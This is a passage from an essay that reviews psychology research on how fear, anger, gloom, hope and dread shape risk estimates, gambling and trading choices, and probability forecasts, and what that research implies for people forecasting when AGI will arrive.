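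In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found this pattern both in people who were already fearful or angry and in people they had made fearful or angry. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, which is hard to explain if only the pleasantness of a feeling matters.

The third step leaves open how fear would change a timeline. A frightened person who sees AGI as a danger might think it more likely to arrive by 2030. But someone who merely feels more uncertain might spread their probability more widely, putting more on both 2028 and 2060, without moving the middle of the distribution. Participants in the experiments gave single ratings, which can't distinguish these effects.

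A sense of certainty may also make people think less carefully. *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* (Polyportis, Kokkinaki and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people who felt angry, disgusted or contented relied more on who had sent a message, and less on the quality of its arguments, than people who felt afraid, worried or surprised. If this carries over to AI timelines, a contented person may be more likely than a worried one to copy a date from someone they admire, which would count against treating visible worry as a sign of copying.

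In experiments, Polyportis and colleagues compared emotions that involve uncertainty, such as fear and hope, with emotions that involve certainty, such as anger and happiness. Fear and hope led people to expect more pleasure from pleasant experiences, and more displeasure from unpleasant ones, than anger and happiness did. Someone in a hopeful mood might therefore exaggerate how good life with AGI would feel, without changing their mind about when AGI will arrive.

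### The national experiment of November 2001

Two months after the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Lerner and three colleagues tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the method. People answered at home through their televisions. A random third wrote about what made them most angry about the attacks, another third about what made them most afraid, and the rest about what made them most sad. Each group then saw a picture and heard an audio clip chosen to strengthen the emotion. The angry group saw people celebrating the attacks, the frightened group got a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sad group saw a pregnant widow in mourning.

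Everyone then estimated the percentage chance that each of eight events would happen to them and to the average American within a year. Five events concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were routine, such as catching flu. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, the main paper on the experiment, reports that fear raised estimates and anger lowered them. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap.

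Angry people also supported tougher policies, even though they thought the danger was less likely, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). It could likewise be a mistake to assume that people who demand strict AI laws must have short timelines.

The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people on average gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by an attack in the next year, and gave the average American 48%. In a representative sample these two figures should be equal, because the average of everyone's own risk is the average American's risk. A survey about AI could run the same check by asking workers how likely AI is to take their own job within five years, and how likely it is to take the average worker's.

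Both figures were also far too high. For 20% to be right, terrorist attacks would have had to hurt about 57 million Americans within a year, and nothing close to that happened. Anger therefore made people's estimates more accurate, and fear made them less accurate. The angry people didn't necessarily reason better, because their estimates had started too high and anger happened to lower them. Excitement would have improved Ben's score in the same way if he had started ten points too low. Fear would help more than anger among people who underestimate a risk.

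The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether fear raised the estimates, anger lowered them, or both. The emotions also weren't purely carried over from elsewhere, because people who had been thinking about terrorism then judged the risk of terrorism. A warning about anthrax frightens people and also gives them a reason to expect an attack. The estimates of routine risks, such as flu, are a cleaner test.

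In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) studied some of the same people again a year later. Fear again raised risk estimates and anger lowered them, and this time the emotions also changed people's judgements about risks in the year that had just passed. People's estimates had changed since 2001, but they tended to remember their old estimates as closer to their new ones than they had been. This is another reason for someone like Emma to write her forecasts down.

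### How well the effects have held up

Mandel and Vartanian (2010), in *Bush v. Bin Laden*, added the missing neutral group. They showed 120 students in Toronto a frightening clip from *The Silence of the Lambs*, an angering clip from *My Bodyguard*, or a film of abstract shapes. In what looked like a separate study, the students then rated how much of a threat either George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden posed. The clips aroused the intended emotions, but neither fear nor anger significantly changed the ratings.

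The experiment had only 40 students for each emotion, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Most students had also probably formed firm opinions of both men by 2006. Mandel and Vartanian also cite an earlier study in which more fearful people gave higher estimates of deaths from terrorism and natural disasters, but angrier people didn't give lower ones. They suggest the gap in the national experiment may have come mainly from fear.

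In *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking*, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 68 samples with more than 9,000 people in total. On average, more fearful people took fewer risks and gave higher risk estimates. The correlation was modest, at about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation between people, and it varied a lot from study to study.

Suppose people's probabilities of AGI by 2030 have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.22, someone whose fear is one standard deviation above average would be expected to give a probability about four points higher than average (0.22 × 20). Large disagreements about AGI would need some other explanation. This is only an illustration, because the studies didn't ask about AGI and many measured choices, not estimates.

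Mayiwar and Björklund (2021) did not find the contrast between fear and anger in the largest of the three preregistered online studies they report in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*. They randomly assigned 643 Americans to think about something in the COVID-19 pandemic that made them either afraid or angry. The two groups then made similar choices between a safe and a risky plan for saving jobs, and gave similar ratings of how likely they were to spend six months out of work or marry someone wealthy. The likelihood questions didn't measure a single outlook very reliably, so they may have missed a small difference.

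The estimated effect of fear has therefore shrunk from striking to small on average, and the effect of anger is even less certain. Forecasters who notice they are frightened have some reason to check whether their estimates are too high, but those who notice they are angry have much less reason to raise theirs.

### Stepping back from the emotion

Mayiwar and Björklund mainly wanted to know whether *distancing* changes fear's effects. Distancing means imagining that an event is far away in time or space, or looking at it as an uninvolved observer would. In their first study, they measured how often 370 people did this when something bad happened to them. In their second, they told 470 people to imagine each decision either as very distant or as right in front of their eyes.

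One of the decisions concerned a company about to lay off 6,000 employees. One plan would save 2,000 jobs for certain, while the other had a one in three chance of saving all 6,000 and a two in three chance of saving none. The more fearful people leaned toward the safe plan if they didn't distance themselves, and toward the gamble if they did.

The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant in both studies, but neither pattern was significant on its own. The results suggest that distancing changes the relationship between fear and risk taking, but they don't show that fear has no effect when people distance themselves. This difference did not appear in the third study, in which people either relived the upsetting event or imagined their lives ten years later.

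In that third study, people who imagined their lives in ten years were slightly more optimistic about their own futures than people who relived the event, averaging 3.42 against 3.16 on a seven-point scale. Less fear seemed to account for the difference. Mayiwar and Björklund couldn't say which group was more accurate, because nobody followed up to see whether participants later experienced events such as losing a job or marrying into money.

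This exercise is a poor fit for people who fear AGI. Imagining life in ten years is calming for someone worried about a pandemic that will probably be over by then, but someone who expects AGI in five years would be imagining what they fear. Mayiwar and Björklund also warn that distance may strengthen some emotions. It tends to weaken fear of an immediate danger, such as a snake on the path, but it may intensify anxiety about remote and vague threats. A forecaster might do better to use the exercise on feelings about a quarrel at home than on fear of AGI.

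### Spotting a hazard and estimating its probability

Some research suggests that fear can make people better at noticing danger. In *Understanding How Negative Emotions Affect Hazard Assessment Abilities in Construction* (Chong, Liao and colleagues, 2025), 22 male students in construction-related subjects watched film clips, then judged whether photographs of building sites showed a safety hazard. They were right 65.22% of the time after frightening clips such as *House of Wax*, 59.55% after angering ones, and 54.86% after neutral ones such as *March of the Penguins*.

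The gap of ten percentage points is doubtful. Chong and colleagues also give separate averages for two equal halves of the group, and these imply about 59% for the neutral clips and a gap of only six points. The significance tests are doubtful too. The abstract reports an *F* value of 0.027 as significant, but *F* compares the differences between conditions with the ordinary variation in the data, so a value that low would mean almost no difference.

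Sixty per cent of the photographs contained a hazard, so a student who answered "hazard" every time would have scored 60%. Fear may have made the students readier to say "hazard" without making them any better at recognizing one. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, 60 contain a hazard:

| | Hazards flagged (of 60) | Safe scenes flagged (of 40) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm student | 36 | 16 | 60 |
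| Frightened student | 48 | 24 | 64 |

The frightened student spots 12 more hazards than the calm student and raises 8 more false alarms. Both students flag hazardous scenes 20 percentage points more often than safe ones, so neither is better at telling them apart. If only 30 of the 100 photographs contained a hazard and each student flagged scenes at the same rates as before, the calm student would give 60 correct answers and the frightened student 52.

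In *The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), twenty postgraduates looked at pictures of everyday scenes, 30% of them high-risk, and pressed a key when they thought the risk was high. After upsetting films, they pressed the key more often and answered correctly less often than after cheerful ones. But they all saw the upsetting films last, so tiredness may also have affected their answers.

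Even a real improvement in spotting hazards wouldn't be an improvement in estimating probabilities. An inspector may notice a loose scaffold board that could hurt someone, but to estimate how likely it is to do so this year, the inspector needs to know how often people walk on it and how often such boards give way. In Chong and colleagues' study, students' average risk ratings on a five-point scale were almost the same after frightening clips (3.35) and neutral ones (about 3.30).

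A frightened forecaster might likewise think of six routes to early AGI where a calm one thinks of three. The extra routes are worth listing, but each still needs a probability, and the forecaster should spend as much effort looking for things that could delay AGI. A team could have a worried member draw up the list and others estimate the probabilities, though no experiment here tested that arrangement.

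### Whether gloom brings accuracy

The idea that unhappy people see the world more clearly comes largely from Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson's *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979). Students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a light came on, and estimated how much control they had over the light. When they had no control but the light came on often, or earned them money, non-depressed students tended to think they had some, while depressed students' estimates were more accurate. Psychologists called this *depressive realism*.

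When people have no control over an outcome, a low estimate of their control is correct, so gloomy people can do well on such a task without being especially perceptive. To show that they are perceptive, they would need to do just as well when the outlook is good.

Later research has mostly weakened the claim. Moore and Fresco (2012), in *Depressive Realism*, combined 75 studies and found that depressed people were more realistic by only 0.07 standard deviations, and were still slightly too optimistic on average. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran a preregistered test with 246 online workers and 134 students, using a version of the original task and a separate measure of overconfidence. They found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms were more realistic about their control or less overconfident.

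A grim forecast about AI is therefore no more credible for being grim. Gloom, like hope, could make the predicted date earlier or later. These studies also can't show that gloom makes timelines less accurate, because judging your control over a light is very different from forecasting a technology.

### Finding the source of a mood

If an incidental emotion affects a forecast, noticing where the emotion came from may reduce the effect. For *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their mood as information about their lives, but stop doing so once they see that it came from the rain.

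The first half of this result has not held up well. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather where they lived, and found no reliable effect on life satisfaction. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap and colleagues, 2017) reported nine experiments, which found much smaller effects of mood than the original ones. If a mood barely changes someone's answer, there is little bias to remove by naming the mood's source.

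Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté (2013), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, tested a similar idea on decisions about risk. They gave people a test of how well they understood the causes of emotions, then made some of them anxious about something unrelated to the decision. Anxiety made low scorers avoid risk more than it did high scorers. In a second experiment, telling people where their anxiety came from removed this difference. The low scorers apparently could set their anxiety aside, but hadn't worked out that it was irrelevant. (Some research on investors also links telling feelings apart with better decisions.)

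For a forecaster, this suggests asking "What am I feeling, and what caused it?" before writing down a number, which is close to Wentworth's advice about anger and hunger. The question is quick to ask, but Yip and Côté measured how much risk people took, not how accurate their probabilities were. It is also easier to answer when the anxiety is about an upcoming speech than when the subject is AGI and someone may be worried about a new model, their rent and their health all at once. Telling that person to ignore their anxiety could lead them to also ignore what they noticed about the model.

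In an interview about Lerner's work, NPR passed on three suggestions for policymakers: recognize that fear and anger change how you see the world, run your ideas past someone else, and get some sleep. These are sensible inferences from the research, but the experiments above didn't test whether they improve forecasts. Forecasts about AI timelines are seldom urgent, so there is usually time for all three. Someone who makes an estimate on a bad day can make another later in the week and look into any difference.

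## Gambling and trading studies that link feeling to performance

In the experiments on fear and anger, researchers could usually tell whether a feeling changed people's answers, but seldom whether it made the answers worse. This is easier to judge in gambling and trading studies, because every choice wins or loses money. In some of these studies, people with stronger feelings did better.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

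Damasio's patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They had largely normal intelligence but weak emotional reactions, and they made poor decisions in everyday life. Damasio's explanation, the *somatic marker hypothesis*, goes roughly like this:

1. When a choice turns out badly, the person has an emotional reaction in the body, such as sweating or a faster heartbeat.
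2. The brain learns to connect this reaction with the option that led to it.
3. When the person considers a similar option later, some of the reaction returns and acts as an alarm. After a good outcome, the returning reaction acts as an incentive instead.
4. These reactions, or *somatic markers*, help the person choose, sometimes without the person noticing them.

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested this with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw cards from four decks. Every card wins a fixed amount, but some cards also carry a loss. Players don't know how often the losses come, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

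| Decks | Win per card | Losses per 10 cards | Net result per 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad decks | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Two good decks | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

The bad decks look better at first. In one of them, a player wins $100 nine times in a row before the first loss of $1,250.

For *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues measured players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more just before drawing from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks. When the researchers paused the game at this stage to ask what was going on, players couldn't yet say which decks were bad. On average, they had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain it by about the 80th.

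The patients never developed this response before bad choices. Some worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals guide people before they know what to do, and that without those signals, knowledge may not be enough for people to choose well.

If they are right, a person who works with AI models every day might have a sound feeling about the technology before they can give reasons for it. The first LessWrong commenter, who wanted a model whose workings others can inspect, would then be asking people to ignore some of their evidence.

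### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. The original researchers had only asked players to say all they knew and how they felt about the game. People may leave a lot out of such an answer, especially things they aren't sure of.

Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and more specific ones to another 20. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average win or loss, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. From the 20th card onward, most could identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. They reported this more reliably than they acted on it, perhaps because some were still trying out the other decks. Maia and McClelland (2005) add that at least 80% knew by the 50th card that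 the $50 decks were better. The players in the original experiment might therefore have sweated because of something they already knew.

Sweating also doesn't show whether an option is good or bad. Other researchers changed the game so that the good decks had the larger swings between wins and losses. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, which they preferred. Bechara's group suggested that these responses were positive markers. But if people sweat before both good and bad choices, they need some other signal to distinguish the two, and Maia and McClelland point out that nobody had found one.

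In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their hypothesis is about whether people have an emotional signal, not whether they are aware of the facts. They thought the best evidence was that the patients could know which decks were bad and still choose them. They also asked why the patients who knew this didn't sweat, if sweating simply results from knowledge.

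Brain damage could explain this without somatic markers if it cut the connections from knowledge to both sweating and behaviour. The patients may also have had a narrower problem with giving up a choice that used to pay. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer started with a run of wins, similar patients did about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland concluded that the evidence neither disproves nor requires the somatic marker hypothesis.

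Neither side had recorded skin responses while asking the more specific questions. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, did so with half of their 32 participants and asked the rest the original questions. Most participants knew enough to choose well by about the 40th card, and until then their skin responses before a draw didn't differ between decks. But those who went on to work out the game had reacted more strongly after losses from the bad decks. This fits the idea that emotional reactions help people learn, though paying closer attention might also make people both react more and learn more.

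The link between sweating and performance is fairly weak in healthy people. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies in *Sweating the small stuff* and found a correlation of 0.22 between the strength of people's skin responses before drawing a card and how well they played. In eight studies, the difference between responses to good and bad decks was smaller, at 0.10. These figures may be too high, because studies that found no effect are less likely to have been published.

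Results are also mixed for games in which the odds change, which are more like AI forecasting. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes two such studies. In one, players had larger skin responses after losses than after gains, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far the game had progressed. In the other, players had larger responses after gains.

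The dispute suggests a way to question someone who feels that AGI is near but can't say why. You could ask them specific questions, such as which tasks the latest model completes that the previous one failed, how often it needs help, and what it still can't do. Their answers may account for the feeling, as the students' answers accounted for their choices. If so, the forecast should rest on the answers, because counting the feeling as well would repeat Dan's mistake of counting the demonstration twice.

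### Patients who invested better

Even if emotional signals help people choose, patients who lack them may not do worse than healthy people at every gamble, because a lack of fear is sometimes an advantage. Damasio described a patient who drove safely across an icy road by remembering not to brake, while other drivers braked in panic and skidded.

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), tested whether the same could happen with money. They gave each participant $20 and offered 20 rounds of a simple gamble. In each round, the participant could keep a dollar or invest it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. The expected value of investing was therefore

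0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25,

compared with $1 for keeping the dollar. Someone who invested in every round would finish with less than $20 only if tails came up seven times or fewer, which has a probability of about 13%.

Fifteen participants had damage to brain areas involved in emotion. The researchers compared them with 19 healthy people and seven patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain.

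| | Damage to emotion areas | Healthy | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Rounds invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Rounds invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups invested often at first, but only the patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion continued to do so. Healthy people became much more cautious after losing a toss, although the coin had the same odds every time.

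The final amounts partly reflect luck, so how often people invested is better evidence than what they won. Someone who invests in 83.7% of rounds should finish with about $24.20 on average, and someone who invests in 57.6% with about $22.90. The patients' choices therefore account for about $1.30 of their $2.90 lead over the healthy group, and the rest came from luck in the coin tosses.

All 15 of these patients had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, where the high-paying decks have ruinous losses, so players do badly if losing doesn't put them off. The same lack of caution helps in the coin game because the risky choice is the better one. If tails had paid only $1.50, each investment would have lost 25 cents on average. At the same rates of investing, the patients would have finished with about $15.80 and the healthy people with about $17.10.

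The two games also differ in that players knew the odds in the coin game but had to learn them in the card game. Shiv and colleagues suggest that emotion may be more useful when the odds are unknown, which would seem to favour relying on gut feeling in forecasting AGI. But because the games differ in both respects, we can't tell which difference explains the results. As with anger in the terrorism experiment, whether an emotion helps depends on what the person would have thought or done without it.

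### Twenty days of investing

Comparing healthy people who feel a lot with those who feel little is more useful for understanding AI forecasters than studying people with brain damage. Seo and Barrett, in *Being Emotional During Decision Making* (2007), made this comparison among 101 members of investment clubs in the north-eastern United States.

Each investor received $10,000 in imaginary money to invest in 12 unnamed stocks, whose prices followed those of real companies. On each of 20 business days, they looked at the market and their own results, rated how well words such as "excited", "nervous" and "calm" described their feelings, and then bought or sold. Their real payment was between $100 and $1,000, depending on how their results compared with the average of the 12 stocks.

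Seo and Barrett calculated three things about each investor's feelings:

- *Intensity* was how strongly the investor felt on average, whether the feelings were pleasant or unpleasant.
- *Control* was how little the riskiness of the investor's portfolio changed with their mood. An investor who took more risks when happy scored low, and so did one who took fewer.
- *Differentiation* was how well the investor told feelings apart. If someone's ratings of "sad", "angry" and "nervous" always rose and fell together, they were probably just reporting that they felt bad.

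| | Correlation with investment returns |
|---|---|
| Intensity of feelings | 0.23 |
| Control over their influence | 0.27 |
| Telling unpleasant feelings apart | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Telling pleasant feelings apart | 0.04 (not significant) |

Returns had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so an investor whose feelings were one standard deviation more intense than average would be expected to earn about 0.6 points more (0.23 × 2.5). An investor whose control was one standard deviation better than average would be expected to earn about 0.7 points more. These differences are modest, and most of the variation in returns had other causes.

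Seo and Barrett propose that intense feelings help by focusing people's attention and making them work harder, while control keeps those feelings from biasing the decision. Intensity and control were almost uncorrelated (0.02), so an investor could easily have both. This supports the second LessWrong commenter's view that strong emotion and careful thought can go together, at least when choosing stocks.

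The evidence that telling feelings apart improves returns is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Investors who distinguished their unpleasant feelings better had more control (a correlation of 0.23), and investors with more control earned more (0.27). Seo and Barrett argue that telling feelings apart improves returns through this control, which would fit Yip and Côté's finding about people who learned where their anxiety came from. But if the benefit came only through control, the correlation with returns would be about 0.06 (0.23 × 0.27). Overall, investors who distinguished their unpleasant feelings better earned no more than the others, and if anything slightly less.

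Investors also saw their results just before they rated their feelings, so higher returns may have caused more intense feelings rather than the reverse. The measure of control has a similar problem, because an investor who bought stocks on the first day and hardly traded again would probably score well on it whatever they felt.

The investors also didn't usually feel very much. Their average intensity was 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none of them could finish with less than $100. Seo and Barrett warn that extremely intense feelings may take up so much attention that people make worse decisions. Someone lying awake over the end of human work may feel emotions well outside the range of intensity they studied.

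A later paper by Seo, Goldfarb and Barrett, *Affect and the Framing Effect Within Individuals Over Time* (2010), examined how feelings changed the risks that 101 investors took in a 20-day simulation. People tended to take more risks after losses, but did so less, or not at all, if they had pleasant or unpleasant feelings. They tended to avoid risks after gains, but this tendency disappeared or reversed if they felt good. Feelings can therefore weaken an existing bias as well as create a new one. Shiv's healthy participants, by contrast, took fewer risks after losing, so there doesn't seem to be a single emotional response to losing money that a forecaster could correct for.

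### Heart rates in a laboratory market

Daily ratings of investors' feelings can't show whether a feeling came before or after a decision. For the *Management Science* paper *Emotional Engagement and Trading Performance*, researchers recorded 128 people's heart rates while they traded with each other at Monash University in Australia. The paper calls any measurable change in the body an "emotion", whether or not the trader was aware of it.

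In each of 16 sessions, eight people traded a single stock that lasted 15 periods and then became worthless. At the end of each period, every share paid $0, $0.25, $0.50 or $1.25 in experimental money, with equal probability, for an average of $0.50. A share was therefore worth 15 × $0.50 = $7.50 at the start and $0.50 less after each payment. The researchers explained this to everyone, but in most sessions the price rose well above the stock's value and later collapsed.

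The researchers then tested which came first, the change in heart rate or the event in the market:

1. For each trader, they tested whether recent heart rates helped to predict what happened next in the market, beyond what the market's own recent history could predict. They also ran the test in reverse, to see whether the market helped to predict heart rate. (Economists call this *Granger causality*, although it shows only what helps to predict what.)
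2. They did this for three things: how far the trader's own orders were above or below the stock's value, how many shares the trader held, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell.
3. They repeated the tests for several possible delays, because heart rate takes about five seconds or more to start responding to an emotion and may not peak until 20 or 30 seconds.
4. Finally, they checked whether traders with stronger links in either direction earned more or less.

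This produced 33 estimates. If heart rate had nothing to do with earnings, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about 82% (1 − 0.95³³). The researchers therefore used a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, or about 0.0015 here. They also ran a broader test that didn't assume any particular delay, and corrected it for the six combinations of market measure and direction.

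The two results that survived were that traders earned more if their heart rate changed before they placed orders at inflated prices, and less if it changed after their holdings did. The researchers suggest that a heart-rate change before an order may be a sign that the trader is thinking, which is more useful before acting than afterwards. They acknowledge that reacting to outcomes can also help people learn.

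Both results come from ten sessions that began with three minutes of soft nature sounds, which the researchers used to lower heart rates so that later changes would be easier to detect. When they pooled all 16 sessions, only the result for reactions after trades remained significant (corrected p = 0.045). They had expected the other six sessions to add noise, and standard statistical criteria favoured analysing them separately, but the encouraging half of the finding depends on that separation.

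The finding is also about beating other people. Trading only moved money among the eight people in a session, because the dividends didn't depend on who owned the shares. If all eight had developed the more profitable pattern of heartbeats, their average earnings wouldn't have increased. And since the researchers had told everyone how to work out what the stock was worth, a good trader mainly needed to judge how long others would keep overpaying. That skill might help someone invest in AI companies during a boom, but it is different from estimating when AGI will arrive.

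### What a gut feeling can learn from

The people in these studies got quick feedback on their decisions. Players in the Iowa gambling task saw the result of every card, Shiv's participants watched 20 coin tosses, and Seo and Barrett's investors checked their returns each day. If emotional signals come from experience, as the somatic marker hypothesis holds, this kind of feedback could train them. But someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years may have to wait all five years for the result of that one forecast.

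Suppose Ivan tests AI models and often has a strong feeling about whether a model will complete a task. He writes down his guess before each of 20 tasks and gets 14 right. Tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 6% of the time, so he has some evidence that his feeling helps him predict the results. If he also feels that AGI will arrive by 2030 and turns out to be right, that is much weaker evidence, because a coin toss would have been right half the time.

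Ivan's feeling about tasks might still help him forecast AGI, since what models can do now is part of the evidence. But he also needs to estimate how long progress will continue at its present speed and whether shortages of chips or electricity will slow it, and testing models gives him little practice at either.

Even extensive experience can mislead people about rare events. A player in the Iowa Gambling Task who has drawn nine winning cards from the deck with the $1,250 loss has good reason to like that deck, but is about to draw the loss. A researcher whose intuitions formed during decades of slow progress in AI could be making a similar mistake, and so could a young engineer who has only seen fast progress. Neither has seen AGI arrive, or seen a long effort to build it with today's methods fail.

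A timeline forecast also has to give probabilities, whereas these tasks only required people to make choices. A player in the Iowa gambling task can do well by feeling that one deck is worse than another, without knowing how often either loses. In the coin game, the researchers supplied the probabilities. Seo and Barrett's investors came closest to forecasting, but their returns also depended on how much risk they were willing to take, and nobody asked them how likely a stock was to rise.

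A forecaster who wants to train their intuition could answer many smaller questions about AI that resolve within weeks or months, and note how they felt each time. After a few hundred answers, they could check whether they had been more accurate when they felt excited, afraid or calm. They would then know how far to trust their feelings on questions like these, though applying that to AGI would still be extrapolation.

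## Scored forecasts and the pull of hope and fear

Unlike the gamblers and investors, who only had to make choices, a timeline forecaster has to state a probability. Psychologists have tested whether wanting an outcome makes people rate it as more probable, and researchers running forecasting tournaments have scored people's probabilities against what happened. Many forecasts about AI have also reached their resolution dates since 2025.

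### Whether wanting something makes it seem likelier

People who want an outcome usually expect it more than people who don't. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover win. But Krizan and Windschitl (2007) warn in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* that a correlation like this doesn't establish desirability bias. What people know about a candidate may shape both whom they prefer and whom they expect to win, and some people back whoever seems to be ahead. Similarly, an engineer impressed by a new model might both hope for AGI and expect it soon, without the hope causing the expectation.

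To find out whether wishes change expectations, researchers have to change what people want. Most have done this with a card game in which drawing a marked card wins the player money in some rounds and loses it in others. They tell the player how many cards in the deck are marked, and before each draw the player predicts whether the card will be marked.

Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples, totaling 841 people, from games of chance. The odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't. For example, if 40% of players predicted that a marked card would be drawn when it would cost them money, about 60% would predict it if it would win them money.

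The effect nearly vanished when researchers asked how likely the outcome was or how confident people felt. In nine samples with 286 people, wanting the outcome raised these ratings by only 0.01 standard deviations. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* explains the difference as biased guessing. A player who knows the chance is 50% but has to say yes or no tends to guess the outcome they want. Asking "Will we have AGI by 2030?" and accepting only yes or no therefore invites more wishful thinking than asking for a probability.

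The card games may understate the problem for AGI, though. Players who know that half the cards are marked can easily calculate the probability of drawing one, but there is no similar way to calculate the probability of AGI. For contests and other more realistic events, Krizan and Windschitl found a small effect on stated probabilities (0.20 standard deviations), but it came from only five experiments with very mixed results. In one pair of experiments, researchers put people on arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and each side rated its own chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than its opponents did. In another experiment, people who would earn money if a teammate won a trivia quiz were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music.

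Many people seem to accept that hope and estimates should be separate. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that people generally recommend feeling optimistic about an event but don't recommend overestimating its likelihood. People may not be able to follow this advice, however.

### A season of football forecasts

A small cash prize may not make people want an outcome very much. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) studied people who cared more. They asked American football fans to predict the winner and margin of games in every week of the 2008 season. The main analysis covers the 386 fans who answered at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week for predicting margins accurately, and a website showed everyone's earnings.

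The fans predicted a win for their favourite team about 69% of the time, but those teams won exactly half their games. At the end of the season, after four months of results, the fans were as optimistic as they had been after four weeks.

Over the season, the fans got better at telling which games their favourite team would win and which it would lose, but they still predicted too many wins. A hopeful AI forecaster could similarly become good at judging which milestones will come first while expecting all of them too early.

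Massey and colleagues checked whether hope was responsible. They allowed for the bookmakers' expectations, the quality of each team and how familiar fans were with it, and found that fans were still about 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for their favourite team. Fans were also more optimistic in weeks when they wanted the win more. The bias was largest in close games. When bookmakers gave their favourite team about a 50% chance, fans predicted a win about 70% of the time.

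These fans didn't necessarily believe that the chance was 70%, because someone who thinks it is 51% will also predict a win. But they also predicted margins that were too favourable, which is harder to explain as guessing between two even options. Fans might instead have predicted wins out of loyalty, without believing their own predictions. In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey offered some fans $50 for picking the winner of a single game, and the optimism persisted. *Not by desire alone*, a later paper on desirability bias, counts these results among those that have eased the doubts Krizan and Windschitl raised.

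If clear results every week didn't correct the fans' hopes, experience alone is unlikely to correct those of someone forecasting AGI.

### Dread

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people also convince themselves that what they dread won't happen. In the first of their five experiments, participants briefly saw a pattern and said which of two types it was. One type carried a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds, and the other was harmless. The answer had no effect on the shock, but a correct one could earn money, so participants had a reason to report what they saw. In later experiments the threat was losing money.

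Over the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones. The gap was larger when the patterns were hard to tell apart. Accuracy bonuses up to 200 times as large made no clear difference in the first three experiments. In the fourth, people could look for longer, and the larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking among those who put in more effort and became more accurate. When the researchers presented the money as a possible gain, wishful thinking disappeared.

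The effect on probabilities was smaller than one might expect from these figures. People in the shock experiment also said how confident they were, and on average they put the chance that they had seen the threatening pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%.

If the same thing happens with AGI, people who dread it may read an unclear benchmark result as a sign that progress has stalled, and forecast a later date. Onlookers usually suspect frightened people of forecasting too early a date. However, participants in these experiments could do nothing about the shock except feel better for a few seconds, while someone who expects AGI can prepare for it and may not want false comfort.

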